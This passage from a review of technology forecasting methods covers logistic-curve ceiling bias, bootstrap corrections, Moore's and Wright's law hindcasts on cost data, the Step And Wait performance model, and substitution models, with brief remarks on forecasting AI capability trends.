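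At 5% of the ceiling, however, the two noise models generate almost the same data, with typical errors of about 10% and 9.5% of the level. So if one fit gives a median near L and another gives 0.4L, much of the difference must come from the fitting method. The regression estimates also never exceeded 2L, although much higher ceilings would often have fitted about as well. At a noise level of 0.5, the bias reversed and the median estimate of the ceiling was too high.

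Older studies do support a downward bias at moderate noise, but a smaller one. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, simulated the Bass model of adoption and fitted it by nonlinear least squares. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the imitation parameter, q, by 30%. They blame ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* adds that the direction in which the estimates drift as data accumulate can depend on how skewed the true adoption curve is.

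Theodore Modis, who had fitted logistic curves for 22 years, reports the same tendency in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). In his experience, every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and noisy data make this worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. He did this for the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later his forecast was still 18% too low.

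With common fitting methods and moderate noise, the estimated ceiling is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The size of the error varies too much between methods for a general correction, such as doubling every estimate.

### How much of the curve is enough?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to answer this question. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the same rule with 95% confidence.)

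Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, got much worse results from a small experiment with 16 points per series and a true ceiling of 1. The fitting software found no solution when the data stopped at 12% of the ceiling or at the midpoint. Estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 with data up to 88% of the ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 with data up to 95%.

The two results are compatible. Cook's noise was fixed at 5% of the ceiling, so it was about seven times as large as the signal at the start of the curve. Cook also gives the full range of the estimates, which is always wider than a 90% range. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the noise, and half the curve is enough only when the measurements are fairly good. *Sigmoids behaving badly* likewise finds that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

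Collecting more data from the early stage of a curve is a poor substitute for seeing its later stages. A reader of Cook's post ran a Bayesian fit on 10,000 observations from the early part alone. The fit put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), but the ceiling and the inflection date remained very uncertain. Measuring an AI capability weekly instead of quarterly would have the same limitation. An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons also has this limitation if progress is still near the bottom of the curve.

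### Correcting the estimate with a bootstrap

If a fitting method makes predictable errors, a forecaster can measure them on simulated data and correct for them. Wagenvoort does this with a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model. It works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic to the real data, and note how far the last observation is from the estimated inflection point.
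2. Generate many artificial series with the estimated growth rate and noise level, and cut them off at different stages of the curve. Their true ceiling can be any number, such as 10,000.
3. Fit each artificial series in the same way. For each stage, calculate the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling and the average estimated distance to the inflection point.
4. Find the stage at which that distance best matches the one from the real data, and divide the real ceiling estimate by that stage's ratio.
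5. Keep the corrected ceiling fixed and estimate the other parameters again.

Suppose the first fit gives a ceiling of 4,000 and an inflection point seven years ahead. Fits to artificial series cut off at 5% of their true ceiling also place the inflection point seven years ahead, and their estimated ceilings average 0.4 times the true value. The corrected ceiling is then 4,000/0.4 = 10,000.

The artificial ceiling can be arbitrary because the Fisher-Pry transform depends only on the ratio L/Y. Multiplying both the data and the ceiling by ten leaves the fit and its relative error unchanged. If the noise had a fixed absolute size, however, it would matter less with a larger ceiling, so the forecaster would have to know the true ceiling to generate suitable artificial data.

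In 1,000 test series that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, L, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4L to about L. The range containing the middle half of the estimates widened from 0.2L–0.55L to 0.6L–1.25L. The correction removes the average underestimate but adds no information about the ceiling, so a single corrected estimate can still be far off.

The test also favoured the correction, because the artificial data came from the same model as the data to be corrected. A forecaster with real data has to guess the type of noise and needs good estimates of k and the noise level. Van den Bulte and Lilien's 30% error in q, the Bass model's counterpart of k, suggests that k may be hard to estimate well. In Wagenvoort's tests, doubling the noise to 0.2 weakened the correction, and the median corrected ceiling was only 0.3L to 0.8L for series that stopped at 1 to 5% of the ceiling. The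 method worked much better when Wagenvoort supplied the true growth rate and noise level, so most of the error came from estimating them.

Real adoption data can be noisier still. Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar capacity from 1975 to 2024 and estimated a noise level of 0.52, at which a typical early point is off by a factor of 1.7. The two electric vehicle series have only 15 yearly points each, with noise levels of 0.42 for share of new sales and 0.36 for share of the fleet. The corrected curves put solar capacity at about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, five times its 2024 level, and electric vehicles at about 70% of new sales, up from about 20%. Wagenvoort presents these figures as illustrations of the method, and they deserve little weight as forecasts because the simulations gave erratic results at a noise level of 0.5 and Wagenvoort calls the correction unsuitable for very noisy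 data.

### When the ceiling is not fixed

Every simulation described here assumes that the true curve is an S-curve with a fixed ceiling. Under that assumption, raising a ceiling estimate that is typically too low brings it closer to the truth on average. But a real technology may stall at the original estimate, or a successor may continue growing far past the corrected one. If the true curve is exponential, a logistic fit can still produce a finite ceiling, and the bootstrap will replace it with another.

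A moving ceiling is also hard to distinguish from a biased estimate of a fixed one. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the Bass model to twelve real innovations as later data came in. On average, the estimated ceiling rose about 5% for each 10% rise in observed adoption. Their simulations produced about the same drift with a ceiling that never moved, so the drift alone isn't evidence that the market was growing. They add that population growth, or economic and marketing influences that the model leaves out, could cause a similar drift. For six of the innovations, they tried more flexible models that allowed for such influences, and the estimates drifted even more.

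Researchers need complete historical records to learn how often real technologies follow a fixed S-curve and how well a fit to their early years would have predicted the rest. Wagenvoort and colleagues use such records, from 120 mature technologies, for a separate backtest.

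## Hindcasts of technology costs: exponential against power law

Costs have no ceiling to estimate, and researchers have collected dozens of long cost records. Three linked studies have used these records to compare Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. All three rely mainly on a Santa Fe Institute database, so they do not independently confirm one another.

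### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, beer, aluminium and many industrial chemicals. Each record has 10 to 39 consecutive years of cost and production data. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law (which uses annual production) and two combinations. One combination, proposed by William Nordhaus, uses time and cumulative production, and the other, proposed by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, uses annual and cumulative production.

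Nagy and colleagues tested each formula from every possible starting year, fitting it to all the earlier data and forecasting costs in the later years. The production-based formulas predict the cost at a given level of production, so their scores do not include the difficulty of forecasting production itself.

The errors grew in a regular way. If T is the forecast horizon in years, the typical absolute log error (here in base 10) follows

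√|error| ≈ a + bT

For the five formulas kept to the end, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With mid-range values, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula was worse at long ones, probably because its extra parameter fitted noise. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

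Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium.

Part of the error at short horizons arises because Nagy and colleagues fitted the curves by regression, and a regression line need not pass through the latest observation. For example, solar costs had risen for a few years before 2009, so the solar forecast from that year begins with a sudden drop back to the long-run trend.

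### Cost as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start each forecast at the latest observation instead. They write Moore's law as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural log of cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative when cost falls. The shock n(t) is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the level of a random walk, whereas in a regression on time it affects only that year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts more accurately than the regression on average, especially at short horizons.

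To forecast T years ahead, take the average of the last m yearly changes as the estimated drift, μ̂, and extend it from the latest value:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂T, where μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t − m)]/m

The intermediate values cancel out, so the estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations in the window. The forecast error has two parts:

error = T(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next T shocks

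Each future shock has variance K², so T of them add K²T. The estimated drift is an average of m shocks around the true drift, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by T, which multiplies its variance by T². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

error variance = K²(T + T²/m)

For example, if K = 0.3, m = 6 and T = 3, the variance is 0.09 × (3 + 9/6) = 0.405. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.64 in logs, so a typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9. The table extends the example to other horizons, and its last column includes a correction explained below.

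| Years ahead, T | Variance from future shocks, K²T | Variance from the estimated drift, K²T²/m | Standard error | As a factor | Factor with autocorrelation, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.80 | 6.0 | 10.6 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the trend. This is a serious problem for AI series, because many cover only a few years.

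The formula also shows when extending the trend is better than forecasting no change. A "no change" forecast is subject to the same future shocks but leaves out the drift, which adds an error of μT. Extending the trend is therefore better on average only if the size of the true drift is greater than K/√m. Aluminium made from ore became about 2% cheaper a year with K = 0.08. With m = 5 the threshold is 3.6%, so "no change" should do better. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper a year with K = 0.15. Their threshold is 6.7%, so five yearly changes are enough to make the trend useful.

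In practice, the forecaster must estimate K from the same few data points. This raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.67 when m = 6. The scaled errors then follow a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In the three-year illustration, estimating K rather than treating it as known widens the 95% range from a factor of 3.5 either side of the forecast to a factor of 5.1.

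### The correction for autocorrelation

In real cost records, a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one. Statisticians call this positive autocorrelation. It can be a by-product of the data, since yearly averages of a random walk are autocorrelated even if its shocks are not. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by carrying a fraction θ of each shock over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

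They keep the same simple forecast, but its error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(T + T²/m)]

When θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gives an approximation for when m and T are both large, which is the earlier variance multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The multiplier is 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

### Checking the formula on 53 technologies

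Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used only the last five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them up to 20 years ahead. They then divided each error by the estimated K for its technology and by the growth in error that the model predicts at the forecast's horizon. If the model is right, these scaled errors should all follow the same distribution, whether they are for milk or memory chips, one year or twenty years ahead.

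With θ = 0.63, the real errors approximately matched the predicted distribution. Because overlapping forecasts share data and tend to be wrong together, Farmer and Lafond judged the fit by simulating 10,000 copies of the dataset. In 16 to 21% of the copies, depending on how they measured the gap, the errors deviated from the predicted distribution more than the real errors did, so they could not reject the model. They did reject a model with θ = 0.25. A model without autocorrelation fit even worse, predicting squared errors about half as large as the real ones.

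This test supports the formula less strongly than it may seem, because Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 to match the size of the forecast errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25. Something besides year-to-year autocorrelation may therefore be making the errors larger, such as occasional changes in the trend, which the model leaves out. They say they cannot establish whether the model is correctly specified. There is better support for how the formula predicts errors will grow with the horizon, because a single value of θ matched the errors reasonably well across 20 horizons.

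Forecast errors kept shrinking as the window length m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's rate of progress is stable. This is evidence against discarding data just because they are old, at least for costs.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which could mean that exponential trends eventually slow. But few of the records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

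Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly log rate of improvement. Transistors and DNA sequencing became cheaper much faster than milk, and their costs strayed much further from trend. If AI measures follow the same pattern, their rapid growth is no reason to expect unusually accurate forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their central estimate for 2030, based on 33 years of fairly steady decline, works out to about $0.15 in 2013 dollars. The standard error 17 years ahead is still a factor of 2.8, and they put the probability that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price at about 5%.

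### The same method for experience curves

François Lafond, Farmer and colleagues then applied the method to Wright's law, also known as the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing and electric ranges because of problems with the production data. If X is the yearly growth in the log of cumulative production, their model is

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ωX(t) + n(t)

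Here ω measures how strongly cost responds to production. The forecast starts at the latest cost and adds the estimated ω times the total growth in log production over the next T years. Without autocorrelation, its error variance is

σ²[T + (sum of X over the next T years)²/(sum of X² over the past m years)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If production keeps growing at a constant rate, the second term reduces to T²/m, exactly as for Moore's law. If production will grow twice as fast as before, the second term becomes four times as large. In the three-year illustration, this raises the standard error from 0.64 to 0.90, or a factor of 2.5. Wright's law can say what happens when production speeds up, but its forecast then relies more heavily on an uncertain estimate of ω. Power laws linking an AI model's prediction error to its training compute have the same weakness.

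Estimating ω accurately requires past production to have grown unevenly, so that the data show how cost changed when growth was faster or slower. In these records, cumulative production usually grew too smoothly for this. Cumulative milk production in the United States less than doubled over 78 years, and the estimated ω of −2.6 implies that a doubling would cut the cost by 83%. That estimate also depends on a guess about how much milk farmers had produced before the data begin.

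Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws by dividing their errors by the same K. The errors were highly correlated, so when one law was too optimistic about a technology, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall. Its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

Wright's law had this small advantage in a test that gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Moore's law used only past costs. Lafond and colleagues conclude that if experience continues to grow exponentially, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate. For solar modules, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, with costs falling about 12% a year.

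Other researchers have found larger differences, in both directions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which experience curves did far better than time trends. They also cite Magee and colleagues (2016), who measured experience by yearly patents and found that costs still fell exponentially where patenting had not grown exponentially. A better test would need many technologies whose production suddenly sped up or stalled. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases. They suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse than Wright's over longer periods, partly because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over the very long run.

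### What the cost datasets leave out

None of the formulas in these three studies levels off at a limit, which is the most important omission for the choice between exponentials and S-curves. The studies show that exponentials and power laws forecast costs about equally well, but not that either is better than a curve with a floor, because they tested no such curve. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) does test S-curves, but on adoption rather than costs.

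The datasets also have survivorship bias, because successful technologies are more likely to be in them. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which excludes products that failed sooner. Much of the database comes from published experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve when costs have fallen. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased for this reason.

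Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They made this selection using each technology's full record, but a forecaster at an early origin would not have known which technologies would keep improving. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies already known to improve.

Technologies whose costs fall steadily may be rare. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Yet only 13 of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied failed their test for improvement, so their sample may over-represent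 technologies that improved. AI forecasters may be selecting in a similar way, since the capability measures that attract attention are often those that have risen quickly.

The sample is also mostly industrial. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records end before 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. Unlike a tonne of ammonia, which is the same product every year, a television or computer changes so much that its price per unit doesn't reflect most of the progress.

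Long records have much more influence than short ones, because the number of possible forecasts from a record grows roughly with the square of its length. Milk alone supplied 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, and about a fifth of all forecasts made up to 20 years ahead, judging by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list. They found that the overall pattern of errors did not change when they gave each technology equal weight or randomly left out half of the technologies. But these checks cannot correct for technologies that were never in the database. INET Oxford, the University of Oxford institute where Farmer and Lafond work, plans a new public resource on technological change that will cover energy and AI.

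### Later tests on energy technologies

Way and colleagues applied the experience-curve method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They forecast costs from a series of past dates, again using the deployment that later occurred. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and noisy, but the ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

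They also compared the record with projections from the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs in 2020 would have been about 3.9 times their actual level. At solar power's long-run rate of decline, about 10% a year, they would have been 1.8 times the actual level. The modelling teams did not intend their projections as forecasts, and solar is an unusually successful technology, so this is a favourable case for trend extrapolation.

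Many of the energy models use Wright's law but add limits, such as a maximum speed of deployment and a floor below which cost cannot fall. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. This is the closest evidence here to a test of a cost curve that levels off, and the models had costs levelling off much too early. However, the modellers assumed the floors instead of estimating them from data, so the failure is stronger evidence against assumed limits than against the existence of a limit.

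In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years by experts and with Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked them against costs in 2019. The laws' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' central forecasts were closer to it. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

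All the methods in the 2021 comparison, including the two laws, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and changes in society and markets had transformed the whole energy sector. If so, the six forecasts failed partly for the same reason, so they are not independent evidence. Forecast ranges that are well calibrated across many decades and industries can still miss together in one industry over one decade. Forecasts of several AI benchmarks could also miss together, because the same investment and research drive progress on all of them.

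More recent work has mostly dealt with technologies that are too new to have a trend. The dataset paper *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) is a partial exception. It reports that many published projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for new technologies. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, then use the answers to choose a likely range of experience rates from older technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. This test covered only three technologies, all successful, so it does not show how the method would perform on one that failed to get cheaper.

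Even when forecasters agree on Wright's law and the rate of learning, they have to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolysers that different reasonable choices lead to materially different cost forecasts. Suppose each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, and total production of all electrolysers doubles while production of one new design grows eightfold. The new design's cost falls by 20% if learning is shared across all designs, but by 49% if learning comes only from the design's own production, which doubles three times.

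## Hindcasts of technical performance: smooth curves, steps and successive technologies

The cost hindcasts compared exponentials with power laws but included no curve that levels off. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) also tested S-curves, using data on technical performance. They collected records from six markets (external lighting, desktop memory, display monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries). Each record tracks the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Each year's value is the best performance of any product on sale that used a given technology, so it stays flat until a better product comes out.

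### A five-year test on 25 technologies

Sood and colleagues fitted each model to the data up to 2004 and forecast 2005 to 2009. For each technology, they averaged the absolute log error over the five years. The table shows the median of these averages across the 25 technologies. Some versions of the models also used covariates (background facts such as a technology's year of introduction and number of competitors).

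| Model | Median log error, no covariates | As a factor | Median log error, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Gupta (irregular steps) | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| Tobit II (irregular steps) | 0.41 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| "No change" | 0.24 | 1.27 | – |

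"No change" beat all four smooth curves, even when they had covariates. Its lead over the logistic could be chance in a sample of 25, but the exponential did clearly worse. Only Step And Wait, the model that Sood and colleagues designed, had a lower median error than "no change". On their other measure, which divides each error by the actual log value, "no change" scored 6%, while Step And Wait scored 5% without covariates and 7% with them.

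### How Step And Wait makes a forecast

The Step And Wait model has two parts, one that predicts how long performance stays flat and one that predicts the size of the jump that follows.

To predict the next wait, the model combines a technology's own history with that of the others. Without covariates, its formula simplifies to a weighted average:

expected wait = (n × own average wait + w × typical wait)/(n + w)

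Here n is the number of waits so far, and w is the weight on the typical wait, which the model estimates from all the technologies together. Suppose w is 3 and the typical wait is 5 years. A technology with three past waits averaging 2 years then has an expected wait of (3 × 2 + 3 × 5)/6 = 3.5 years. The model predicts the size of the next jump in the same way. A new technology has n = 0, so its forecast depends entirely on the other technologies. Sood and colleagues present this as an advantage, but they report errors only for technologies that were already on the market.

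They made a similar adjustment to the smooth curves, assuming that each technology's parameters came from a shared distribution. This generally produced better forecasts than fitting each technology separately.

### Why "no change" did so well

Few technologies improved much during the test. The model predicts average waits from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps, with a median of 4.5 years, so a typical technology would take only about one step in five years. Step And Wait's median error was zero in both 2005 and 2006. A staircase forecast is exactly right only if it predicts no step and none occurs, so at least 13 of the 25 technologies must have made practically no progress by 2006, and any curve that predicted steady growth was too high for them.

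A simple calculation shows how far ahead a trend line should start to win. Suppose a technology's log performance jumps by J every W years, and the forecaster knows both numbers but not when the next jump is due. For a forecast T years ahead, with T less than W, the chance of a jump is T/W. The expected absolute error of "no change" is therefore J × T/W. A trend line from the latest value predicts a rise of J × T/W, and its expected error is

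2J × (T/W) × (1 − T/W)

The trend line's error is smaller than that of "no change" once the forecast horizon, T, is more than half the wait between jumps, W. If the jumps come completely at random, the threshold is 0.69W. With a wait of 4.5 years, the trend line becomes the better forecast two to three years ahead. "No change" should therefore be more accurate for about half of the five-year test, even if long-run growth is perfectly exponential. For an AI measure that jumps every two months, the trend line would be better after about six weeks.

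Most of the technologies also improved slowly. The median growth rate in Sood and colleagues' exponential fits is about 14% a year (0.13 in logs). The test period may have been unusual too. All 25 forecasts start from the same date, so a general slowdown between 2005 and 2009 would count against every growing curve.

Sood and colleagues shifted each smooth curve to pass through the last value before the test. This usually made the curves more accurate, so a wrong starting level alone does not explain why they did worse. But the shift could reduce accuracy when the last value came just after a jump, because the curve would then start above the long-run trend and keep climbing.

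The data also suit the staircase model, Step And Wait, because Sood and colleagues assume that nothing improves between one announced product and the next. Their detailed results suggest that its advantage is smaller than the medians imply. With covariates, its median error is 0.13 against 0.30 for the exponential. But the mean of the published errors is 0.41 against 0.42, and Step And Wait was more accurate on only 13 of the 25 technologies.

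Step And Wait did best when performance changed little or not at all, and did worse on several of the hardest technologies to forecast. For laser printers, its average error was a factor of 4.0, against 2.6 for the exponential. For fibre optics, the factors were 3.4 and 2.2. Someone worried about being surprised by rapid progress might reasonably prefer the exponential despite its higher median error.

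### Steady improvement at very different rates

Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise across markets. Its doubling every 18 months means a log growth rate of 0.46 a year, and only fibre optics and wireless data transfer approached or exceeded that rate. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double. These results rule out a universal doubling time, but a technology can still grow exponentially at a slower rate.

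*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found that exponential curves fitted well in all 28 technological domains it studied, while power laws that used patents as the measure of effort fitted well in fewer than half. A domain includes every design that does the same job using the same body of knowledge. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports that performance improves by 3.1% to 65% a year, depending on the domain, and that each domain's rate is roughly constant over time.

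"No change" is a decent five-year forecast when performance rises 3.1% a year, because the total rise is about 17%, but not when it rises 65% a year, which makes it at least twelve times as high.

The two studies also measure different things. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes the 71 measures in Magee and colleagues' data, most of which track performance per dollar or per unit of another scarce resource, such as volume. Performance per dollar can improve whenever prices fall, even if no better product appears. Sood and colleagues follow one technology at a time and ignore price, so their records should show more flat stretches, even if the domain as a whole improves steadily.

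However, Magee and colleagues fitted curves to past data and report no forecasts scored on later years. They counted a fit as good if its R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was above 0.7 and it passed tests of statistical confidence. R² can be high even when progress has stopped. If log performance rises in a straight line for 20 years and then stays flat for 5, a straight line fitted to all 25 years has an R² of 0.98. If the plateau lasts another 15 years, so that half the record is flat, R² is still 0.80.

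*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* offers an explanation for why performance improves exponentially and why the rate differs between technologies. Inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones, so the stock of ideas grows roughly in proportion to its size. How quickly these ideas improve a product depends partly on how strongly its components interact. Changing one part of an engine often causes problems in others, while computer chip designers can work on parts more independently. The explanation makes steady exponential improvement plausible but does not predict how long it will last.

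*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), by Singh, Triulzi and Magee, extends the approach to 1,757 domains, estimating each domain's rate of improvement from patents rather than measuring its performance. According to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, the estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 288.8% for network management software, and more than 60% are below 12.5%. If these estimates are roughly right, most technologies take more than five years to double in performance. AI capability measures are closer to the fast end, so a "no change" forecast looks better when tested on typical technologies than it would for AI.

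### Forecasting a replacement that already exists

A single curve does not show what happens when one technology replaces another. The Fisher-Pry substitution model instead fits a logistic to the new technology's share of the combined market. It assumes that the new technology will eventually replace the old one completely, so the forecaster can set the ceiling at 100% instead of estimating it. If the share rises from 5% to 10% in two years, the model predicts that it will reach 50% about 5.9 years later. If the second figure is really 9%, the predicted wait is 7.3 years. The forecast also fails if the new technology settles into a niche or another technology replaces it first.

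The Norton-Bass model also allows the total market to grow. For two generations, the numbers in use are

S₁ = m₁F₁(1 − F₂) and S₂ = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are Bass adoption curves that rise from 0 to 1. The older generation has a potential market of m₁, and the newer one adds m₂ further buyers while taking over the older one's users. If both generations spread in the same way, the forecaster can estimate the shape of F₂ from the older one's data, but needs other sources for the newer one's launch date and m₂.

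The original Norton-Bass model doesn't separate people who upgrade from people who skip the old generation. Jiang and Jain's *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (2012) separates these groups and reports better fits and forecasts than earlier models. Michalakelis (2009) reports fairly accurate forecasts of the change from second- to third-generation mobile phones in several European countries. These results support using the models to forecast adoption once a known successor is on the way, but they provide little evidence about how well the successor will perform or when an unknown one will appear.

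The time between generations of a technology varies widely. Pae and Lehmann, in *Multigeneration innovation diffusion*, studied 45 technologies in 15 industries and found gaps ranging from 2 years for memory chips to more than 30 years for steelmaking. They also found that people adopt the next generation more slowly after a longer gap. It is therefore risky to assume that a new generation will spread like the last one, or that the next will arrive after the usual interval.

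Benson and Magee use performance trends to predict when a replacement will take off. If the old technology now performs at level A and improves at rate a, while the new one performs at level B and improves at the faster rate b, their performance will be equal after

ln(A/B)/(b − a) years

Suppose the new technology has a tenth of the old one's performance, and its log growth rate is 0.35 a year against 0.05 for the old one. The new technology catches up in 7.7 years. If its rate turns out to be 0.25, it takes 11.5 years.

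Benson and Magee expect adoption to speed up around the crossover. They tested this on music and video, comparing how much media a dollar could deliver over the internet and on discs sent by post, and judged that both cases supported the idea. But they picked two famous successes and calculated internet costs from data up to 2010, so the test was not a forecast from an early date. A crossover may also be temporary. Sood and colleagues note that LCD monitors first overtook cathode-ray monitors on screen resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

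### Fitting several waves

Stacked logistics are meant to describe a series of such replacements. As the formula for their sum showed, they can produce an exponential if new waves keep arriving on schedule. A forecaster who uses them has to predict the next wave's ceiling and date before any data on that wave exist.

Perrin Meyer and Jesse Ausubel, of Rockefeller University, developed much of this approach. Their bi-logistic model adds two S-curves together, and their "loglet" analysis allows any number. In *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (1996), Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel applied the approach to populations, on the theory that inventions raise the number of people a country can support. For England, they fitted one S-curve with a ceiling of 5 million people and a second that added 48 million. For Japan, the ceilings added up to 136 million.

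Later population figures give a rough test of these ceilings. England's population kept growing past the fitted limit of 53 million and was about 56.5 million at the 2021 census. Japan's population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has fallen since, which a sum of rising logistic curves cannot reproduce. Both forecasts were off by less than 10% at those dates.

For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues fitted four waves and admit that other combinations fitted equally well. They then drew a larger S-curve through the waves' midpoints, much as Burg and Ausubel later did for chips, and got a limit of about 390 million people around 2100. They call the exercise "acrobatic" and say that the method does not predict what comes next. They add that the larger curve had worked in other studies, but only after the fact.

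Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying Capacity*, tried a different approach, with a logistic whose ceiling also rises along a logistic:

dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/L(t))

They fitted it to the populations of several countries. It describes a rising ceiling neatly, but the forecaster must now estimate the old ceiling and the size, speed and midpoint of the increase. The data contain no information about the increase until it begins.

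Forecasts made with stacked logistic curves before the next wave are harder to find than fits made afterwards. Jin and colleagues made one for AI development, but it predicts that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040, which is too far away to score.

### Airspeed, chips and disk drives

The airspeed record is a popular example of a trend that successive technologies sustained for a time before it stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on AI forecasting, describes three or four generations of technology behind the record, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Each improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a faster successor.

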